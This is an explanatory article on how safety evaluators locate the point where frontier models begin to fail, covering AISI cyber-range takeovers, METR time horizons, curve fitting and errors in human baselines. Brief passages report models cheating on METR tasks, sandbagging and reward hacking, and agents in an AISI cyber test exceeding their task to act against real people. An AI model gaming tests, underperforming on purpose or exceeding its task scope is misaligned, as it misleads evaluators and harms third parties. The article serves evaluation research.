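# Capability boundaries of frontier AI models: how safety evaluations define and locate the point where models begin to fail

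## What is a capability boundary, and what does a safety evaluation use it for?

A capability boundary is the level of task difficulty at which an AI model's success rate falls to a specified figure under a specified test method. Safety evaluators look for this point in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, above all on tasks that could do severe harm: attacking computer networks, making biological or chemical weapons, and doing AI research without people. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains in its overview *Frontier Capability Assessments* that developers want to know whether a model has abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without strong safeguards. They use the test results when deciding on safeguards and further development.

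A case from April 2026 shows why the definition has to be so precise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

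Mythos Preview took over a network like this three times but failed more often than not, so whether it "can" do so depends on what counts as a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something when, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By "tried" they mean only that the task best explains the output. If a model is really adding, for example, its answer changes when the numbers change but not when the question is reworded. On their account, the reliability required varies with the ability. For some harmful abilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

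A 30% success rate is too low for payroll software but may be enough for an attacker. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success and failures had no consequences, ten attempts would produce at least one takeover about 97% of the time. If the first failure alerted the victim and ended the attack, the chance would stay at 30%. A yes-or-no result hides these differences, which is a good reason to ask for a success rate instead.

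### The definition

Let d*(m, e, p) be the difficulty at which model m, tested under protocol e, succeeds with probability p. Success rates generally fall as tasks get harder. Evaluators fit a curve to results from many tasks, and d* is the difficulty at which that curve crosses p.

The idea of a capability boundary comes from psychological testing. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 kinds of demand. They defined a model's ability as the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success. On knowledge of the natural sciences, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3, on a scale whose top band began at 5. Its chances are even at 4.3, better at 3 and much better at 2, though it can still fail questions below 4.3. A boundary is meant to describe the model itself,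 whereas an average score also depends on the mix of questions in the test. The model's average on the same questions was 62%, and Zhou and colleagues note that adding extra copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40% but leave the 4.3 unchanged.

Evaluators also need a scale for difficulty. In cyber evaluations, they often use the time a skilled person takes, which requires a human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same task). AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter cyber exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

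The m has to refer to one exact version of a model, because developers save successive checkpoints during training and two checkpoints can carry the same public name. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that it achieved six takeovers in ten attempts on The Last Ones, up from three for the earlier checkpoint. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributed part of a public argument over whether Mythos Preview outdid OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to confusion between checkpoints. Some benchmark scores came from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so the people quoting those scores may have been right about that version.

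The e stands for the test protocol, which includes every choice about how evaluators test the model. Each attempt at a task is a run. During a run, the model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. It also has a token budget, a cap on how much text it can read and write, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt, the number of attempts, the feedback and the scoring rule are also part of e. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and it can involve better prompts, better tools, a larger budget or further training. Harding and Sharadin compare such conditions to the lighting in a room where somebody is sorting Ming vases from forgeries, because poor light lowers the person's score without changing their skill.

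AISI gives a good example of a complete statement of a capability boundary. With 2.5 million tokens per task, in its own testing setup, it estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. Without the token budget, that statement would have no definite meaning. When AISI lifts the cap for the newest models it tested in that study, the same models succeed so often on the same tasks that it can't calculate a boundary.

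Leaving out the 80% is just as misleading, because a lower success rate p gives a higher boundary d*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks, for a fixed computing budget, into those where a model's chance of success is practically zero, those it solves reliably, and a high-variance region in between. A model begins to fail where the reliably solved tasks end and the middle region begins, but it may still succeed occasionally on much harder tasks. The first Mythos Preview result is well within that middle region. If The Last Ones were a typical 20-hour task, d* would be about 20 hours at p = 0.3 and somewhat less at p = 0.5. But AISI had only two such simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and it doesn't compute a boundary from them.

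### Why a measured boundary is a lower bound

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The words "at least" follow from the definition of a capability boundary.

An attacker has no obligation to use AISI's protocol. Suppose an actor A, who might be a lone criminal or a state agency, has some set of protocols within reach, given A's money, skill and access. What matters for safety is the best of them:

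D(m, A, p) = the largest value of d*(m, e, p) over all protocols e open to A.

If the evaluators' protocol belongs to that set, its boundary cannot exceed the largest in the set: d*(m, e, p) ≤ D(m, A, p). The measured boundary is therefore a lower bound on D(m, A, p).

A model's capability can be far above the measured floor. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an older example in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type in a security benchmark. When a different team put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

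The argument holds only if the actor could really use the tested protocol and the test tasks are about as hard as the real ones. AISI's latest results may not fully meet either condition. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a tougher range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took it over in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's news analysis, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start that a real target wouldn't. The result sets a firm lower bound on what the model can do on that range, but a less certain one on what it could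 do to a company with a similar network.

Small samples make the floor even less certain. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

### Why successes and failures count differently

One valid success shows that a model can do the task under some protocol. A success is valid only if it reflects ability rather than luck or memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. With enough luck it could print the right answer to anything, but nobody would credit it with any ability. Memorisation is a more realistic worry. Luck is a poor explanation for a 32-step takeover, so the three successes on The Last Ones establish the ability, but not how reliable it is.

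Failures are much harder to interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed test item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be ambiguous wording, an accident in generating the text or an error in how the grading software read the answer. Even a run of failures can mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the IT part of the network. A newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. This doesn't prove that the earlier checkpoint already had the ability, but it does show that a score of zero can give little warning of a later model's success.

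*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent abilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of the model as it stands, from absent abilities, which the model would need further training to acquire. A model can score low in either case, and also when it refuses a task or sandbags (deliberately underperforms on a test). The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for refusals and sandbagging before they interpret a low score as a capability limit.

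Failures become evidence of inability when the elicitation is good enough, meaning that the evaluators' protocol gets at least as much out of the model as any protocol available to actor A. The measured boundary is then an upper bound for A as well as a lower bound. Evaluators may be able to test a model without its safety training or train it specifically for the dangerous task, neither of which attackers can do.

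Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can never establish an absolute upper bound on a model's abilities, because they have no principled way to know when they have elicited its best performance. That seems right, but as they acknowledge, it matters less for misuse, where evaluators only need to elicit more from the model than attackers can. They can plausibly outdo amateurs but are much less likely to outdo a state intelligence service. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief takes them, attackers can work with the model under nearly the same conditions as evaluators. The problem is worse for a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is trying and with what resources.

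### Thresholds, inclinations and products

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a developer or regulator, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability boundary, by contrast, is something evaluators measure, rarely in the same units as a threshold. Zhou and colleagues complained in 2025 that safety evaluators referred to capability levels that nobody had defined or scaled. AISI says its trend in task length can't show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

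The harm a model can do depends on what its users already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The same boundary could matter a good deal for a state with a nuclear industry but very little for a novice.

A model's ability is also distinct from its inclinations, or what it tends to do. CSIS notes that an obedient model may help a malicious user, and that a model may break rules while trying to be helpful. A test of ability can reveal inclinations by accident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. An inclination can also hide an ability, as in sandbagging.

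The product people use also differs from the bare model because developers add safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures don't measure how hard a network Astra can break into. A refusal doesn't count as a failure when locating a capability boundary, because the model may be able to do what it refuses to do. AISI wanted to know what the models could do, which is partly why it ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards disabled. Some customers also get something close to the bare model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built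 into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

### What failing looks like in each risk area

A model fails at a cyberattack when it cannot complete the steps needed to reach the target, or when it beats weak defences but not strong ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security evaluator Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on individual exercises in simulated network attack and 52% on exercises in evading detection, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

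In biology and chemistry, a model fails when its instructions contain errors that would ruin the work, or when people who follow its advice still can't complete the lab work. A model can fail in one of these ways but not the other. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants, that found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure.

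In AI research and autonomous operation, a model fails when it can't produce a usable result from a long project without a person choosing the direction, catching mistakes or restarting the work.

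## How is the point of failure calculated from test results?

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, developed the best-known method for calculating a capability boundary. METR measures a task's difficulty by the working time a skilled person needs to complete it, and calls the resulting boundary the model's time horizon. In the notation above, the 50% time horizon is d*(m, e, 0.5). METR's method assumes that human working time is a reasonable scale of difficulty for a model, which some researchers doubt.

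### From test runs to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks while being timed. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

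The model then attempts every task inside a scaffold, which METR has already adjusted on a separate set of practice tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues had used about eight runs per task. Reviewers also check for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended.

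METR counts each run as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a run succeeds if it reaches a level based on human performance. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores directly, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, compared with about one hour under the pass-or-fail rule. They think the graded version overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks is usually easier than matching a person half the time.

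METR then fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half. The slope b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are base 2, so the difference between them is the number of doublings between h and t. For example, a task four times as long as h is two doublings above it.

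For each model, the fitting program searches for the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of n, such as crosswords of different sizes, has a weight of 1/√n, so 16 crosswords together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on resampled data. Each time, it randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It allows repeats, so some tasks appear more than once and others drop out. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. If the estimate depends heavily on a handful of tasks, it will vary a lot between resamples, and the interval will be wide.

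Evaluators use the same tasks to estimate every model's horizon, so the errors tend to go in the same direction. If a suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy, for example, every model's estimate will be too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's horizon. This helps forecasters more than it helps a developer who has to decide whether one particular model has reached a fixed level of danger.

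### The 50% and 80% points, worked through

Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. To find the length at which it succeeds with some other probability p, rearrange the formula:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/b)

For p = 0.8, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the two-hour horizon, so P = 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%.

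A slope of 0.6 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. With slopes this shallow, success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp point of failure. The model in the example fails one in five 24-minute tasks and completes nearly one in four eight-hour tasks. Models can also complete tasks much longer than their 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the original study but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

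*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems and tests how much the results depend on the choice of a logistic curve. The paper describes the logistic curve as "a convenient functional form", which does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. It compares this curve with exponential decay, which would result if a model ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every hour of human work in the task. On those problems, the two curves ranked the models in almost the same order and gave horizons of roughly the same size.

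The two curves differ much more for tasks far from the horizon than near it. The table below compares the example model's logistic curve with an exponential curve through the same 50% point.

| Human time for the task | Success rate, logistic curve | Success rate, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 8% | under 0.01% |

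The bottom rows matter most for misuse, where even a 5% success rate may be enough. This model's 5% horizon is 60 hours on the logistic curve but less than nine on the exponential curve. Evaluators can't tell from a 50% horizon alone which curve is closer to the truth, and they have the fewest tasks at the longest lengths. They can interpolate with some confidence between tasks they have tested, but they should be wary of reading low success rates off the far end of a fitted curve.

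Very short horizons are also hard to measure. By the formula, the 99% horizon in the example is about 36 seconds. The original task suite had almost nothing of that length, because its simplest tasks took people up to 30 seconds and the next group started at about a minute. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 1% of the tasks, even a perfect model will score 99%. Failures are also so rare at this level that counting them takes many runs. An evaluator would need 299 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

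### What a string of failures can rule out

The same arithmetic applies when a model fails every time, which is the result developers usually hope for on a dangerous task. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. After six failed runs, the upper limit is about 39%, so a model that succeeds more than a third of the time could fail all six by chance. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

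An attacker may make more attempts than the evaluator did. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The same model would fail all six of an evaluator's runs about 74% of the time. An evaluator could therefore see no successes in six runs even though the model would probably succeed at least once for someone who made 20 attempts.

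The 64% figure depends on the attempts being independent. A 5% average over many targets could mean that every attempt at every target has a 5% chance of success, but it could also mean that the model always beats one target in 20 and never beats the others. In the second case, an attacker with one target in mind gains nothing by trying again.

METR's data are somewhere between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. These task lengths are close to METR's original estimate of GPT-5's horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 models. If runs were independent and the fitted curves were right, all of a model's runs at a given task would agree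 about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time.

Evaluators therefore usually learn more from a new task than from another run at an old one. If a model fails six runs at each of 20 similar tasks, treating them as 120 independent runs would put the upper limit on its success rate at about 2.5%. But if the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the evaluators have only 20 independent observations, and the limit is about 14%. Repeated runs are still useful because they can reveal tasks on which the model succeeds occasionally, where an attacker would benefit from trying many times.

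### Estimating difficulty and ability together

METR's method needs a human time for every task. Item response theory, a set of statistical techniques from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the tasks from the test results themselves. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses this one-parameter version to rate the difficulty of test questions from many language models' answers. A two-parameter version multiplies θ − δ by the task's discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is zero, the result gives no information about ability. A three-parameter version adds a minimum success rate to allow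 for lucky guesses, such as 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options.

The fitting program works only from a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each task and a column for each model. It gives a high difficulty to a task that only the strongest models pass, and a high ability to a model that passes such tasks. Each set of estimates depends on the other, so the program adjusts both to make the whole grid as probable as possible. METR's approach avoids this circularity by fixing each task's difficulty in advance. Kwa and colleagues point out that this also keeps a model's horizon from changing when other models are added to the data.

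Item response theory can take account of which tasks a model passed as well as how many. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the three-parameter version to distinguish models with the same benchmark accuracy but different estimated abilities. The plain Rasch model always gives two models the same ability estimate if they pass the same number of tasks on the same test.

The resulting scale has no natural units, so an ability of 1.7 means little to a regulator. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and difficulty score would not change them. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) address this in *BRIDGE* by relating the scale to human time. They fitted the two-parameter version to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, which cover software repair, machine learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity.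 On METR's tasks, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They could then use this relationship to estimate human times for untimed tasks.

Liu and colleagues estimate that horizons have doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. They describe this as independent validation, but it is only partly independent. They estimated difficulty from model results but used METR's human times to convert it into hours, so any systematic error in those times would carry over.

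Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods more directly by applying item response theory to METR's own data. After rescaling, their ability estimates for the leading models were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the choice of method makes little difference when ranking those models.

The bigger problem for safety work is that item response theory needs varied results from many test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on large samples of people. To get more information from each answer, the paper uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, where developers make it available, instead of only whether the answer is right.

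Test results can't determine the difficulty of a task that every model fails, because any sufficiently high difficulty would explain the failures equally well. The task might be just beyond today's models or far beyond them. For this reason, Liu and colleagues dropped the cybersecurity challenges that no model had solved. But these are the tasks a developer most needs to place on the difficulty scale to say how much safety margin is left.

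### Spending runs near the boundary

Testing is expensive, and many runs add almost no information, such as another success on a ten-second task that the model can almost certainly do. Statisticians measure the information expected from a run by its Fisher information, which for the two-parameter version is a²P(1 − P). For a given a, this is largest when P is one half. One run at a task the model passes half the time provides about as much information as 13 runs at a task it passes 98% of the time.

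In adaptive testing, the testing program starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability and chooses the task that would be most informative if that estimate were right. It updates the estimate after each result and chooses again. For example, a model that passes a 30-minute task might get a two-hour task next. If it passes that, it might get an eight-hour task, and if it fails the eight-hour task, it might get one between two and eight hours. The test can end once the estimate is precise enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this procedure to language models, including models partway through training, where the most informative questions change as the model improves.

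*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports using 90% fewer questions while maintaining overall performance. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the method to graded scores and stops testing two models once it is clear which is better. This used 32% fewer test items and cost 39% less than adaptive tests of a fixed length.

These results come mostly from benchmarks of short questions, and they don't transfer easily to dangerous capabilities. Adaptive testing usually needs a bank of tasks whose difficulty evaluators already know. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that such a bank may not exist for new benchmarks or safety-critical tasks, and that safety testing may require comprehensive coverage anyway. It proposes keeping the full set of tasks and calculating, during the evaluation, whether the results so far are enough to support a conclusion. Another drawback of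 adaptive testing is that different models take different tests, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes in a survey of such methods.

An adaptive test is also limited to the tasks in its bank. If a model can pass all of them, the program will keep selecting the hardest ones available, but the estimate will still have no firm upper limit.

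### The test ceiling

METR has run into a test ceiling, the difficulty beyond which a test has too few tasks to tell strong models apart. Its original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

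The longer tasks narrowed the intervals for strong models. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes under the old suite, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268, and 320 minutes under the new one, with an interval from 170 to 729. Other estimates moved further. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these shifts to the change of tasks and to chance variation between runs. The models themselves had not changed, so the differences show roughly how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks.

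METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as already "nearly saturated". The first clear sign of saturation was the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first put the model's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026, METR found a mistake in its fitting program and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

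The mistake was a small penalty on steep slopes, which is commonly used to keep estimates stable but made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models, but it raised the horizon for strong models because most of the tasks were shorter than that horizon and few longer ones constrained the curve. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

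*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a later note by METR's Alexander Barry, examines how much other reasonable choices would matter. In one check, Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The resulting imaginary model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

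The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fit can only accommodate the failures by flattening the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. A few mistakes on trivial tasks can therefore make a model look more capable of very long ones. This artefact of the fit is a good reason to look at the success rates for each range of task lengths alongside the 50% point.

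Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. The version that used a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that this version predicts better than METR's standard method on nearly all of their measures.

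The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by almost five hours, or 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five of the 228 tasks, a group of research engineering tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

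Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty, particularly for the longest tasks. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. METR's standard intervals treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in these times in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%.

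Barry concludes overall that reasonable changes to the analysis usually leave an estimate inside its published interval. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the intervals are so wide. An interval of 5.3 to 66 hours runs from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of what METR's task suite could measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. A model that reliably solves two of those five has a 40% success rate in that range, and one that reliably solves three has 60%, so a single task can decide whether a model is above or below 50%. METR called measurements at this level "unstable", declined to give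 a precise figure and added a warning to its page that anything above 16 hours is unreliable. It was still developing longer tasks.

Even at the ceiling, the data support the claim that Mythos Preview's horizon on these tasks was at least 8.5 hours, and a lower bound like this may be enough to show that a model has reached a worrying level. The data are less useful for ruling out a capability, because that depends on the upper end of the interval, which at the ceiling comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

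Because there are so few long tasks, the way a few runs are scored can also change the estimate greatly. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. When METR counted those runs as failures, as it normally does, the 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

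## Does human working time measure how hard a task is for a model?

Human working time is a fairly good guide to models' average performance on software tasks, but a poor guide to their performance on any single task. In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rates. A model can still pass one two-hour task every time and fail another every time. The measured time also depends on whom the evaluators timed.

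### How evaluators obtain human times

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The original study used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's essay in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that METR paid the professionals $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Witkin objects that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task.

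Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or longer, so nearly half the attempts are left out. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme encouraged them to guess or to give up early and move on to another task. But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes in four hours and another gives up after six, the task counts as four hours long, and a model that completes it gets too little credit. The bias is worst for long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

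METR times long and short tasks differently. For seven research engineering tasks, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR rated each task at eight hours and used the average human score as the pass mark. For tasks that take seconds, METR staff used a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up could have added tens of seconds to the measured time.

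When too few people succeed at a task, METR estimates how long it takes people, based on its testers' times or the length of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite have estimated times. These include most of the longest tasks, which are expensive to time people on. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

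### How far errors in human times move the horizon

The people METR hires are new to the code they work on. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors five issues from one of METR's own codebases. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The three models tested did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

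Witkin concludes that METR's human times are inflated, and adds that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly. The gap between contractors' and maintainers' times is a serious problem when judging whether a model could replace an experienced engineer. It matters less for an attack on an unfamiliar network, since a human attacker would also be new to it. The effect of the pay is harder to judge, because the same scheme encouraged people to give up early, which shortens the recorded times.

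In a reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how large these effects could be. People work at quite different speeds on the same task, and a systematic error as large as that difference would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

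If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same because it depends on the ratios between horizons. An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose the leading models' horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 28 months, which is four doublings of seven months each. If better-qualified people would still need an hour for the one-hour tasks but only four hours for the 16-hour tasks, the same progress amounts to two doublings of 14 months each.

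Witkin expects an error of this kind, arguing that expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. ErnestScribbler raises a possible error in the other direction. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, METR's long tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons are growing faster than they appear to be. The available data can't show whether this happened.

Estimates of human working time have already affected one measured trend. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, includes annotators' guesses of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues used those guesses, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They think this is partly because the annotators underestimated the easiest repairs the most, which made the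 weaker models' horizons too short and made growth look too fast.

### Equal times, unequal difficulty

Even perfect measurements of human time would not give a sharp boundary between the tasks GPT-5 passes and those it fails. Among tasks that take humans about two hours, the model always passed about a third and always failed another third. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for GPT-5, it would have passed nearly every one of these tasks on roughly half its attempts, so most of the results depended on something other than human time.

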